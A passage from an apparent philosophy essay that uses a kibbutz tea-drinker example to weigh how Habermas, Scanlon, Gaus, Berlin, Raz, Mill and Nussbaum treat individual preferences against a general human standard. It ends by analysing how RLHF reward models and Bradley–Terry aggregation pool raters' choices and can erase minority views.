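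The principle also relies on an ambiguous term, *generalisable* interests. On a strict reading, a norm may serve only interests that everyone has. A wish to drink tea alone would not qualify, and participants would treat it as merely private, which repeats premise (2) of the erasure argument. On a looser reading, a norm may also serve interests that only some people have, as long as everyone can accept the norm. A sociable neighbour could accept a rule that occupants decide what happens in their own rooms, because he would like to use his for card games. The looser reading fits Habermas's principle (U) better, since (U) refers to the interests of each person and doesn't require them to be the same.

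Where no norm is acceptable to everyone, Habermas allows people to bargain. He thinks a compromise between particular interests is fair only if the parties have roughly equal power, and one member facing eleven does not have equal power. So it matters a good deal who decides that her interest is merely particular, and Habermas leaves that decision to the participants, including her.

He can therefore reply to Benhabib that people in a real dialogue can keep their histories and state their own needs. The tea-drinker can tell the neighbour who imagined her loss as 2 that it is closer to 10. Benhabib had reached a similar view. As the political theorist Nancy Fraser reads her, she argued that a universalist theory can meet its own standards only if it replaces solitary reasoning with dialogue, and the generalised other with the concrete one. Fraser was not fully persuaded by how Benhabib connected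 dialogue to the concrete other, since a debate could involve everyone and still admit only claims that anybody might make.

*Benhabib and a Public Space for Concrete Selves* (2017) says that Benhabib found Habermas, like Rawls, too rationalistic and blind to gender. It also says that she put the generalised and the concrete other on a continuum instead of choosing between them. She particularly disliked Habermas's sharp line between questions of justice and questions about the good life. If the tea-drinker said that she couldn't bear the noise in the hall, a chairman who believed in that line might call this a personal matter. Habermas's defenders answer that his participants have to take up one another's perspectives, which they can't do without hearing about personal matters like this.

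The defenders are probably right about the theory, but in practice the tea-drinker still has to attend the meeting, and unlimited discussion favours people who enjoy company and argue well. Stojanov (2023), in *Inclusive Universalism as a Normative Principle of Education*, reads Habermas as treating moral rightness as an endless process of including the perspectives and interests of everyone concerned. If she sat silent, the other members would therefore have to regard their agreement as provisional. That is sensible, but some decisions have deadlines, such as telling the kitchen staff by Friday how many people are coming to supper.

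### What anyone in her position could say

T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Barry applied the same test to institutions. We can apply the test without a meeting, by comparing the complaint one person would have against a principle with the complaints others would have against the alternatives. Small gains to many people do not add up to a single large complaint.

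Scanlon holds that a complaint against a principle must concern what the principle would mean for the person making the complaint, so nobody may reject a principle merely because it is bad for art or nature. The complaint must also rest on generic reasons. *Generic Moral Grounding* (2020) quotes his definition of these as reasons that "people have in virtue of their situation", described in general terms. He argues that in practice we can't know which individuals a principle will affect when we assess it, so we can't base our assessment on their particular preferences.

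Generic reasons can still cover unusual people. Scanlon says that a reason can be generic even if only a few people in a position have it, and he includes people's aims and capabilities in their situation. The result depends on how we describe the position. If we describe the tea-drinker as "a member of the kibbutz", the obvious reasons concern food, work and company. If we describe her as "a member who needs time alone", she has a strong reason to reject the ban. If we mention that she likes her tea at six by the east window, we are no longer describing her situation in general terms. The second description seems right to me as a matter of ordinary judgment, but it doesn't follow from Scanlon's test, and neighbours who regard solitude as a whim would choose the first.

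*Generic Moral Grounding* raises a different problem with one of Scanlon's examples. A mother promises her daughter a sewing machine. The daughter doesn't want one but says nothing, to spare her mother's feelings. Promises bind because people usually want to be able to rely on them, but this daughter doesn't want to rely on this one. Scanlon thinks that if the mother found out, the daughter could not insist on the gift. *Generic Moral Grounding* disagrees, because only the daughter can release her mother from the promise. A third party who reports that the daughter doesn't want the machine might be wrong, or the daughter might have changed her mind.

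But it is odd to bind the mother by an interest that other people have. The paper compares this to inferring that every day in Philadelphia is sunny because most are. Its solution is that the daughter has an interest in being free to *take* an interest in the promise, whether or not she does. A rule about private rooms could likewise cover a sociable man who never shuts his door, leaving him free to start shutting it without anyone claiming that he secretly wants solitude. This is a good use of a general description, but it only extends a common protection to people who don't currently need it. Someone with a rare need still depends on others to describe her position in a way that includes that need.

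### The man who wants a monument

Much earlier, in *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) imagined a man who would forgo a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denied that this preference gives the man as strong a claim to help with the monument as he would have to help getting enough to eat.

Suppose a man values stone for a monument at 10 and food at 6, a hungry neighbour also values food at 6, and their village can help only one of them. If the village goes by strength of preference, it buys the stone. Scanlon would feed the neighbour instead. He calls a standard subjective if it rests only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise, and he observes that our judgments of urgency seem to follow an objective standard.

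The builder might call this erasure. He told the village what matters most to him, and the village ranked his wish below another man's need for food because of what the wish is for. A friend who cared about him for his own sake would surely care about the monument. Scanlon also concedes that the reasons for using an objective standard seem inconclusive and possibly circular. If food is urgent only because most people regard it as urgent, the builder loses because his neighbours don't share his religion, and the monument might count as a necessity in a village of fellow believers.

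How much something matters to a person does not by itself determine how much strangers must do about it. Thomas Nagel wrote in 1986 that if he has a headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop, but that other people have very little reason to care whether he climbs Kilimanjaro, however badly he wants to. If strangers had to serve whatever each person wanted most, those with the most demanding projects could use up the time and money that everyone else needs for their own.

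Scanlon's judgment is therefore a fair limit on aid, as long as the villagers leave the builder free to pursue his project. He may build the monument himself and trade any food they give him for stone. They can admit that he prefers the monument to food. They should also consider whether his wish falls under a more general need that they would recognise in other people, such as a place to worship. The limit on what they owe him doesn't entitle them to control how he lives, for example by pulling down the monument.

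The example mostly favours the tea-drinker. She asks for no help, while her neighbours want her company for their project, the lively dining hall. The contrast is less clear on a kibbutz, because common funds pay for the kettle and the electricity. She is asking for a little aid, and would have to give way if the money were needed for medicine.

### Accepting a rule for private reasons

Scanlon's test may rule out too much. Adams (2001) observes that two complete sets of principles might both be reasonable. If adopting one means rejecting the other, it seems people can reasonably reject either, and then no set passes. This problem is worse for Gerald Gaus, who gave each person's own values a larger role in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011).

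In his later work, Rawls wanted citizens to justify basic laws with reasons they could all share. Gaus allowed them to converge on a rule for different reasons. Three kibbutz members might all support a quiet hour after lunch, one because she likes solitude, another because he prays, and a third because her baby sleeps then. None of them has to offer a reason that the others share. Gaus idealised people only moderately, imagining that they would reason somewhat better than they do now but keep most of their beliefs and values.

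Private reasons can also defeat a rule, so one member's conclusive objection is enough to make it illegitimate. David Enoch argues that real people are so varied that no rule would survive, and the result would be anarchy. Other critics expect libertarians to become dictators, since they could block any law that goes beyond a minimal state.

Schultz-Bergin replies that the critics compare each proposal with a person's favourite, when they should compare it with having no common rule. In his example, Aly is a vegan, Barry wants steak, and both want to have dinner with their friend Chris. Barry may say he will never eat at a vegan restaurant, but refusing would mean giving up his friends' company, so he may well have sufficient reason to accept. Aly, however, would rather skip the dinner than go to a restaurant that serves exotic meats. An Indian restaurant removes much of the disagreement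 because each person can order separately. Letting members decide about their own kettles reduces disagreement in a similar way.

Numbers show how the test works. Suppose that without an agreement there will be no dining hall, and that the tea-drinker and a typical neighbour value the proposals as follows:

| Proposal | Tea-drinker | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, kettles allowed | 8 | 4 |
| Hall, one shared kettle | 5 | 6 |
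| Hall, no kettles | −2 | 8 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

The tea-drinker and the neighbour both prefer either of the first two proposals to no agreement, so those two are eligible. The ban is the neighbour's favourite, but it is not eligible, so the tea-drinker can't end up with it. The members still need a way to choose between the eligible proposals. In *Does public reason require super-majoritarian democracy?*, Ganghof argues from Gaus's work that the best candidate is a majoritarian or similarly neutral procedure. The tea-drinker may not get her own kettle under such a procedure.

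Now suppose she is frail and can't cook, so having no hall would be worth −5 to her. The ban, at −2, is then better for her than no agreement, and a majority may impose it. She objects to the ban as strongly as before, but she now needs her neighbours more. The veto is therefore weakest for the people who depend most on others, which is close to what Rawls disliked in Locke's contract. She could ask the assembly to consider kettles separately from the hall. The ban gives her no benefit over having no rule about kettles, so she could reject it again. The result therefore depends on how the assembly divides up the questions.

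A veto is also better at stopping interference than at obtaining help. If a member needs a ramp and the others must pay for it, any of them who would be better off without the charge can veto it. Schultz-Bergin thinks convergence is more open to social-justice policies than people suppose, partly because everyone loses a great deal without common rules. People may lose that much without a whole system of law, but this is a less convincing reason for them to pay for one ramp.

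According to *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, convergence theorists must also exempt their own theory from the veto, treating their account of legitimacy as correct even when some citizens reject it. A citizen who believes that the majority should decide therefore can't use that belief to veto the procedure. This seems unavoidable, since people can't use a procedure to settle every question about which procedure to use.

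### Who the participants are

Rawls openly includes a general account of human beings in his procedure. The parties know that they can form a plan of life, have a sense of justice, and need primary goods. To that extent, Newman is right to complain that liberal neutrality presupposes a certain sort of person. This assumption does little harm to the tea-drinker, because the parties use what people share to protect their freedom to differ. It is more serious for someone with a severe cognitive disability, because Rawls bases human equality on the capacities for justice and for a plan of life.

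Habermas lets people state their own needs, but they must be able to put those needs into words and defend them in argument. A toddler in a kibbutz children's home can't do that, so an adult has to speak for her, and the adults on the kibbutz disagreed about where she should sleep. In Scanlon's account, a generic human replaces the individual whenever people describe a position too coarsely, as when the neighbours see only "a member". Scanlon's wording allows a more detailed description, which prevents this.

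Gaus says the least about his participants and lets them keep the most of their differences. The tea-drinker would probably do best under his procedure if she can look after herself. A member who can't climb the stairs would do better under Scanlon's, provided the others remember to include the stairs when they describe her situation.

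## Accounts with many values

Scanlon and Gaus ask which rules people could accept, and mostly leave open what makes a life good. Value pluralists say that several things make a life good. If company and solitude are both worth having, and neither always matters more, then the tea-drinker's hour alone and the neighbours' full dining hall each match a different part of the standard for a good life.

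### What pluralists claim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) describes foundational pluralism as the view that there are several basic values, which do not reduce to one another or to a single "super value". A utilitarian who values friendship and quiet only for the happiness they bring is still a monist, because happiness is her only basic value. Berlin and many other pluralists also claim that when basic values conflict, there is sometimes no single right way to rank them.

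The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) calls values incommensurable when they have no common measure, and calls options incomparable when neither seems at least as good as the other. A person can accept that values are incommensurable without accepting that options are incomparable. A neighbour's life and a quiet evening may have no common measure, but saving the life is obviously better.

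Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) contains a well-known test for incomparable options. Suppose a student thinks that a career in law is neither better nor worse than one in philosophy. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. She may reasonably deny that it would, which implies that the careers are not equal either. A monist can answer that one career is better and the student doesn't know which. That may often be true, so the test makes incomparability plausible but doesn't prove it.

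Pluralism is easy to confuse with relativism. A relativist says that solitude is good only from a particular person's or culture's point of view, while a pluralist can say that it is good and that a neighbour who sees nothing in it is missing something. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, distinguishes the two by the rational constraints that pluralism places on what can count as a moral value. A pluralist can therefore deny that counting blades of grass is a basic value, however much someone enjoys it.

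Pluralism also differs from tolerance. A neighbour who thinks communal life is the only good life may still allow kettles, because he sees no point in forcing people to spend time together. Another may agree that solitude is valuable but still vote for the kettle ban to save the hall.

Pluralism about values is different from disagreement between people. People can disagree because some of them are mistaken, and one person can face a conflict of values alone. Yehuda Ben Gigi valued the company of both his children and his friends, but once the children slept at home he could not have both in the evening. Pluralists such as Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams think it is rational in such cases to regret the option one rightly gave up, because the better option does not replace what the other would have provided.

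### Berlin's human horizon

Berlin defined his pluralism in opposition to monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he took monists to believe that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that the true answers fit together. He denied that any of this holds for values. Mercy can conflict with justice, and knowledge with happiness, even when people understand these values correctly.

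If Berlin is right, the kibbutz assembly can't claim that reason requires a ban on kettles merely because company is valuable. It can still say that it has to decide, and that pluralism gives it no reason to favor the tea-drinker. Critics raise the same difficulty about Berlin's liberalism, since it is hard to see why liberty should usually take priority if it is one value among many. Berlin replies that people by nature need to choose, and partly make themselves by choosing. This view of human nature is a reason to give liberty considerable weight, but it doesn't follow from pluralism alone.

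Berlin also thought that human values fall within a common horizon. The encyclopedia interprets this as a boundary around the conduct that other people can understand, whether or not they accept it. Someone who worships wood simply because it is wood falls outside it, as does someone who sticks pins into people only because he likes piercing resilient surfaces, without any thought of the pain. A tyrant's wish to dominate falls inside, because we can easily understand it. Berlin used the horizon to distinguish himself from relativists, whom he compared to people who like their coffee white or black and can't understand each other's taste. The encyclopedia objects, fairly, that I can understand your taste for black coffee without having a reason to share it.

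The tea-drinker passes this test easily, because her neighbours need only understand her. The test is riskier for people with very unusual wishes, since a failure to understand them may be the observer's fault. Diderot had a similar difficulty when he called people who would not conform to justice mad or evil. Berlin, at least, thought that understanding takes imaginative effort, so a puzzled neighbour should ask more questions before deciding that someone is beyond the horizon.

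### Raz on having something to choose between

Raz connects plural values with autonomy, by which he means being part author of one's own life. He describes two people who make decisions all day but are not autonomous, because of the kind of choices they have. A man trapped in a pit has enough food, but can choose only trivial things, such as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so every choice she makes is about survival, and one bad choice could kill her.

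An autonomous person therefore needs an adequate range of options, and Raz thinks several of them must be good. If only one way of life were worthwhile, she could choose only between living well and living badly. So anyone who values autonomy should accept that there are many worthwhile ways to live, and that nobody can combine all of them in one life. In the kibbutz example, a choice of tables in the hall doesn't give the tea-drinker an adequate range of options.

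However, Raz also holds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, and that a government may encourage good options and discourage worthless ones. Somebody then has to judge which options are worthless, and the neighbours might include solitude. But Raz thinks coercion itself damages autonomy, so he would not normally allow it against a harmless pursuit. This means the assembly might refuse to pay for her kettle but could not confiscate it.

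### Mill on one's own mode of life

In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) defends living differently without assuming that values are incomparable. He agrees that custom is evidence of what experience has taught other people and deserves some deference. But their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misinterpreted it. Even a correct interpretation may not suit everyone, because "customs are made for customary circumstances, and customary characters". And a person who follows a custom only because it is the custom gets no practice in judging for herself.

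The point about customary characters helps the tea-drinker most, because she can agree that her neighbours are right about nearly everyone but not about her. Mill compares a life to a pair of boots, which fit a man only if they are made to measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. He thinks people's characters differ at least as much as the shape of their feet, and that a way of life that keeps one person healthy can crush another. He concludes that for a person with a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, her own way of arranging her life is the best, simply because it is her own.

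Mill also recommends "experiments of living", which show other people what works. This gives conformists a reason to tolerate eccentrics, but a weak one here, since the kibbutz is unlikely to learn much from a woman drinking tea. His account of how popularity protects tastes is more useful. In his England, people could like or dislike rowing, cards or chess without blame, because each side had too many people to suppress. Someone who did "what nobody does" was criticized as if they had done something seriously wrong, and Mill thought women suffered more from this than men. He adds that courts treated harmless oddities as evidence of insanity, because juries could not imagine a sane person wanting to live that way.

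But *On Liberty* has its own ideal human being. Mill says a person who lets others choose his plan of life needs only an "ape-like" ability to imitate, and he asks what such a person is worth as a human being. By this standard, a contented neighbour who eats in the hall because everyone does is less developed than the tea-drinker. Mill judges whole peoples the same way. He makes the sweeping claim that custom has stopped progress throughout "the East", though he knew its societies mostly from books.

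Within his own society, Mill limits the harm to individual preferences by denying that superior people may compel anyone to follow them. A contented neighbour may lose Mill's admiration but remains free to live as he does. Mill does not extend this protection to peoples he considers backward, for whom he accepts despotism elsewhere in *On Liberty*.

### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Sen and Nussbaum propose to judge institutions by people's capabilities, which *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, by Nussbaum, describes as what people are actually able to do and be. Nussbaum's version is the best-known attempt to state universal values that still leave room for the individual. Levine, in *introducing the Capabilities Approach*, lists its ten entries: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, which means planning one's own life;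 affiliation with other people; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Nussbaum words them as "being able to" do something, so each secures an option that people may decline or use in their own way. For play, one person may choose chess and another football.

In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), Nussbaum says that her list of capabilities sets a minimum threshold of justice, and that a capability combines "internal formation with external possibility". For example, a woman has the option of free speech only if she has had the chance to learn to read and to speak in public, and if the state doesn't censor people or arrest critics.

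The difference between fasting and starving shows why having the option to eat matters. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains, a person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally badly nourished, but the one who fasts has chosen not to eat. An official who looked only at their weight would treat them alike, and might try to feed both by force. Asking them what they want would not fully solve this, because the starving person's wants may have adapted to hunger. A capability theorist would make food available to both and let the one who fasts decline it. According to Crocker's *Functioning and Capability*, Sen also counts choosing to eat as an achievement separate from eating and being nourished, so the two people differ in what they have done as well as in what they could do.

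This test is harder to apply if the person who fasts has an eating disorder. She has food within reach but may be unable to make herself eat it. If so, her family would be right to get her medical help, although the same reasoning could let officials treat a religious fast as an illness. Anyone trying to tell the two cases apart would have to find out whether the person can stop fasting when she wants to, which her weight doesn't show.

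Some people reject an entry on Nussbaum's list outright. Her example is the Amish, who think it wrong to take part in politics but can support other people's right to vote. They lose nothing as long as voting is optional. A man who thinks play is a waste of time has to pay taxes for a playground, so other people's interests outweigh his wish about the money, but he doesn't have to use the playground. A nun who wants her vows to be legally unbreakable loses more, because the list would keep her legally free to leave. She can still stay for life, and the list protects her if she changes her mind.

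The tea-drinker has a different problem, because being allowed to eat in the hall doesn't give anyone the option of eating in company unless other people come too. Her neighbours could therefore appeal to their own capability for affiliation when they ask her to come. This shows that they need some people to come, but not that they need her every evening. Members who like the hall can provide most of the company, and she might agree to come on Fridays.

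### A list of what is human

Even a list of many different human capabilities describes a general human being rather than a particular person. Nussbaum (2012) calls the areas her list covers "fundamental to a fully human life", which suggests that people whose lives don't include them live less than fully human lives. Stirner objected to measuring individuals against an ideal of the human in this way.

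Nussbaum can answer that her list is a standard for judging governments, not people. If a woman can't get clean water, her government has failed her, but she is no less human. Nussbaum (2014) adds that capabilities leave room for people to understand flourishing in many ways, according to their religious or secular beliefs. This is a good answer for people who have an option and choose not to use it.

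Securing opportunities works less well for people whose bodies rule some of them out. Suppose a deaf woman uses sign language and has no wish to hear. If the entry for the senses requires an opportunity to hear, a government would have to count her below the threshold, whatever she says about her life. One solution is to secure control over an area of life instead of the opportunity to do a particular thing. The government would then ask whether she can learn, work and talk to whomever she likes, and could provide interpreters without treating her deafness as a failure. For children, Nussbaum sometimes requires the achievement itself, such as going to school, because they need it to have options as adults.

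Sen avoids the objection by refusing to fix a list. Nussbaum explains in *Creating Capabilities* (2011) that he uses capabilities mainly to compare the quality of people's lives, so he employs neither a threshold nor a specific list. He prefers to leave the selection to public discussion, which respects differences between societies. But the tea-drinker may do worse under this approach, because public discussion on her kibbutz means the assembly that keeps outvoting her. A list she can cite against the assembly is worth having even if some entries are slightly wrong.

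### Groups and the people inside them

Berlin extended pluralism from values to whole cultures, and thought that no culture should be allowed to crush another. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that people who protect cultures can abandon individuals inside them. Many cultural practices concern marriage, sex and the home, where men usually have most of the power. If a state gives a minority group special rights, the group's older men are likely to speak for it and to benefit most.

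In one of her examples, the French government quietly let immigrant men bring in more than one wife in the 1980s. Officials thought they were respecting the immigrants' culture, but they had heard mainly from husbands. When reporters later interviewed some of the wives, they said polygamy was barely tolerable in their countries of origin and unbearable in France.

Will Kymlicka, a leading defender of minority rights, replied that he supports only rights that protect a group from the wider society, and opposes those that let it restrict its own members. On this view, the state may stop a developer from buying the kibbutz's land but should not help the assembly enforce a ban on kettles. Okin welcomed the distinction but thought it did not cover what happens at home, where a family can control a daughter without breaking any rule an outsider would notice. Other critics said that Okin treated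 minority women as victims and underestimated what their religion meant to them. Narayan found in Old Delhi that some women do value practices that outsiders think oppressive.

That is a reason to ask the women rather than trust their leaders, and Okin herself wanted women, especially younger women, to take part in any negotiation over group rights. Nussbaum's list protects them further because each capability belongs to a person, not a group. Even so, a woman who would lose her family by speaking up may keep quiet even with a sympathetic official.

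### How far people share values

Researchers can find out whether people rate the same values highly without deciding which values are right. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a survey in which people rate more than fifty items as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). He groups the items into ten values, such as benevolence (caring for people close to you) and self-direction (thinking and acting independently).

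In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared average ratings of values in representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, and in samples of teachers from 56 nations and students from 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) usually ranked highest, while power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. In 83 per cent of the samples, the order of values correlated at 0.8 or more with the order across all samples, where 1 is a perfect match.

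These are averages, so they can hide large disagreements within each country. If half the people in every country rate solitude at 6 and the other half rate it at 2, every country has the same average of 4.

In *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011), Ronald Fischer and Schwartz divided the variation in value ratings into differences between countries and differences between people in the same country. They used three surveys, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in 62 countries. Differences between countries typically accounted for about a tenth of the variation or less. Conformity was the main value on which a country's people seemed to share a distinctive view.

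A tenth is a small share. If ratings follow a bell curve and two countries' averages are a typical distance apart, a random person from the country with the lower average would rate the value higher than a random person from the other country about 40 per cent of the time. The figure would be 50 per cent if countries made no difference. This counts against the idea that each culture has its own values, but it doesn't show that everyone agrees. About nine tenths of the variation is between people in the same country or is measurement noise, so a planner who knows which country the tea-drinker lives in still knows little about her.

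Surveys with more specific questions find larger differences. In *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that countries' values had diverged, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, while neighbouring countries had become more alike. In *Universalism* (2025), the economists Alexander Cappelen, Benjamin Enke and Bertil Tungodden asked about 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide hypothetical money between people in their own groups and strangers. How much people favoured their own groups varied widely, both between countries and within them. Because the money was hypothetical, people may have made themselves look better than they are, but their answers do measure whom they would help when helping one person leaves less for another, which a rating of "helpfulness"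 does not.

These results are compatible with Schwartz's, because people can agree that a value is important and disagree about what it requires. For *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Paul Hanel and colleagues asked 630 students in Brazil, India and Britain what behaviour various values brought to mind. Their examples differed between countries and varied widely within each. In a second study, 677 students could usually match the examples to the right values, even when the examples came from another country.

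The tea-drinker and her neighbours might likewise give identical answers to Schwartz's survey, rating both friendship and independence 6. They would still quarrel over the kettle, because she thinks friends should leave one another alone for an hour a day and they think friends should have supper together.

A survey could not settle whether to allow kettles, even if it asked about them. If 95 per cent of people thought that everyone should eat together, the neighbours would still have to assume that a value should count in proportion to the number of people who hold it, and the survey gives no evidence for that. A low rating is also no reason to ignore what someone wants. Tradition came near the bottom of Schwartz and Bardi's ranking of values, but that is a poor reason to stop a man from saying his grandfather's prayers.

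## Specifying values for AI from many people's choices

Companies that build chatbots show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the chatbot to give the kind of answer that people chose. These choices specify values for the chatbot without anyone having to name one. Companies rarely ask people to rate values such as tradition.

### From choices to scores

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict how text continues. Developers commonly turn it into an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to fit a reward model, a second program that scores answers. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly, without changing it too much.

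Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model. If answers a and b have scores u(a) and u(b), the model puts the chance that a rater chooses a at e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)). That chance is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if u(a) is higher by 1, and 95 per cent if it is higher by 3. Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

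The formula describes one person whose choices are a little inconsistent. Developers apply it to many people's choices at once, usually without recording in the training data who made which choice. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the resulting scores describe a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices together. Nobody set out to design this general human, who need not resemble any of the raters.

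### An order that no rater holds

Suppose the tea-drinker asks a chatbot whether she should keep spending her evenings alone. Answer A tells her to join her neighbours, answer B asks what she enjoys about being alone, and answer C tells her to carry on as she is. Sixty per cent of the raters rank the answers A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
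|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The pooled order is B, A, C, which no rater holds. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these choices gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. Those scores imply that raters would choose B over A about 58 per cent of the time, although 60 per cent chose A over B.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores always rank answers by their average win rates, as the Borda count does. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of showing raters any pair of answers, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and a penalty on extreme scores. Developers have limited data, and their reward models have to score similar answers similarly, so actual results may differ. The theorem covers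 hidden context, the paper's term for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as a rater's identity or the instructions she received.

The Borda count doesn't meet Arrow's independence condition, so developers can change which answer comes first by choosing which answers to compare. In the example, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40 if the developers had never shown anyone answer C. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent pretended to rank C above B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and their favourite, A, would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to do this.

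If raters are honest, though, pooling their choices here gives the minority their favourite answer and the majority their second choice, so pooling doesn't always give the majority its first choice.

### Disagreement as noise

The 40 per cent who chose B over A still influence the scores, even when the majority outweighs them. But the Bradley–Terry model fits everyone's choices to a single set of tastes, so it treats disagreement between people as inconsistency in one person. Rousseau similarly told the outvoted citizen that she had been mistaken about the general will, which was also her own. Developers needn't believe this, but they can't recover the disagreement from the finished scores. An answer that half the raters love and half hate can get the same score as one that everybody finds tolerable.

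Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, which widens where raters disagree. They tested it on choices from two groups of raters, one told to prefer helpful answers and the other to prefer harmless ones. In one version of the model, the answers themselves explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness choices and 77 per cent for the harmlessness choices, but only 53 per cent when the two sets were combined. The drop indicated that something affecting the choices was missing from the combined data. The method could alert developers to disagreement about solitude, but developers would still have to decide whose view the chatbot should follow.

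### How far the average can fall

Like rankings, comparisons contain little information about how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises students on college applications. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, and poorer students miss information they need to pay for college.

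Suppose 80 students each lose 1 from reading about the grant and 20 each gain 30. Mentioning it would produce a net gain of 520, yet the answer that mentions it would lose the comparison by 80 to 20. If people always choose the answer they prefer, however slightly, no method can reliably tell from comparisons alone which answer has the higher average value.

Gölz and colleagues make a more hopeful assumption, that people choose less consistently when they care less. A rich student who barely minds the grant would then choose the answer mentioning it almost half the time, while a poor student would choose it nearly always, so their choices carry some information about how strongly they care. They measure what is still lost by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any policy could achieve to the average benefit a method delivers. A distortion of 1 means nothing is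 lost, and a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average benefit they could have had.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), where β measures how closely choices follow preferences. When β is 5, this is about 2.5, so users might get only 40 per cent of the possible benefit. The standard method's worst case is at least about twice as bad when β is large, and it can be far worse when developers also require the chatbot to stay close to the original language model. These worst cases don't show that any particular chatbot does this badly.

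An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that no other would beat on average in head-to-head choices. But if the raters in the tea example always follow their rankings, this method gives answer A every time, because A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, and the minority always get the answer they like least. The guarantee covers the average user but doesn't protect any particular user, which is the complaint Rawls made about adding up satisfaction.

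### What 1,500 people asked for

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, published in June 2026, examines what people say when they can answer in their own words instead of choosing between two answers. It uses PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, who described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. One researcher sorted their answers by the values they mentioned. A second independently sorted a tenth of them and agreed only moderately with the first.

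Truthfulness was the most common request, from 49 per cent of respondents, and no other value reached 25 per cent. Those who wanted truth meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some every side of an argument, and some unpopular views they thought others were suppressing. People also disagreed about whether an AI should seem human. One respondent wanted to feel as if he were talking to a real person, while another found the idea "very creepy". Of the 229 who mentioned this, 131 wanted it, 76 rejected it and 22 had mixed feelings.

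The paper argues that fitting one reward model to such varied wishes risks "algorithmic erasure" of minority views. The researchers didn't train a reward model, so they inferred this risk rather than measuring it. The low percentages also exaggerate the disagreement, because people wrote down whatever came to mind first and may have left out things they already expected, such as politeness.

Still, a single chatbot can't both seem human and not seem human to two people who ask it the same question, so either the 131 or the 76 will be disappointed. The paper is also right that a comparison can't express a wish such as "never sound human unless I ask". A reward model takes the question as input, so it can learn that people want warmth when they ask about grief and brevity when they ask about tax. But it can't learn that this particular woman dislikes warmth unless someone records which choices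 were hers.

A person's choices can also work against her own stated wishes. The researchers checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. Even a chatbot trained only on one such user's choices could learn to mislead her.

### Whose values researchers have in mind

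*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, an August 2026 review, sampled papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cite four influential works. Of these papers, 79 per cent didn't define or describe values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a substitute. In 91 per cent, the researchers didn't say whose values they meant. These figures are approximate, because pairs of readers agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined value.

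The review recommends that researchers stop treating values as "abstract universal things" and study how people form them in particular societies. This would help a developer who has mistaken the habits of American raters for human nature. It would help less with someone whose values differ from those of her own society. If developers model the typical kibbutz member instead of the typical human, the chatbot will still tell the tea-drinker to go to supper. The value surveys by Fischer and Schwartz suggest that such cases are common, since most of the variation in values was within countries.

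The review also describes "alignment without humans", a trend in which researchers replace raters with language models because people are slow, expensive or unreliable. When they do, people with unusual tastes have no input at all, not even ratings that the majority outweighs. Written principles can have a similar effect. According to the PRISM paper, the principles that Anthropic published in 2023 for its chatbot Claude included one about choosing the answer least likely to offend a non-Western audience. To apply it, someone has to imagine what that audience is like, though it includes most of the people in the world.

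### Three ways to be pluralist

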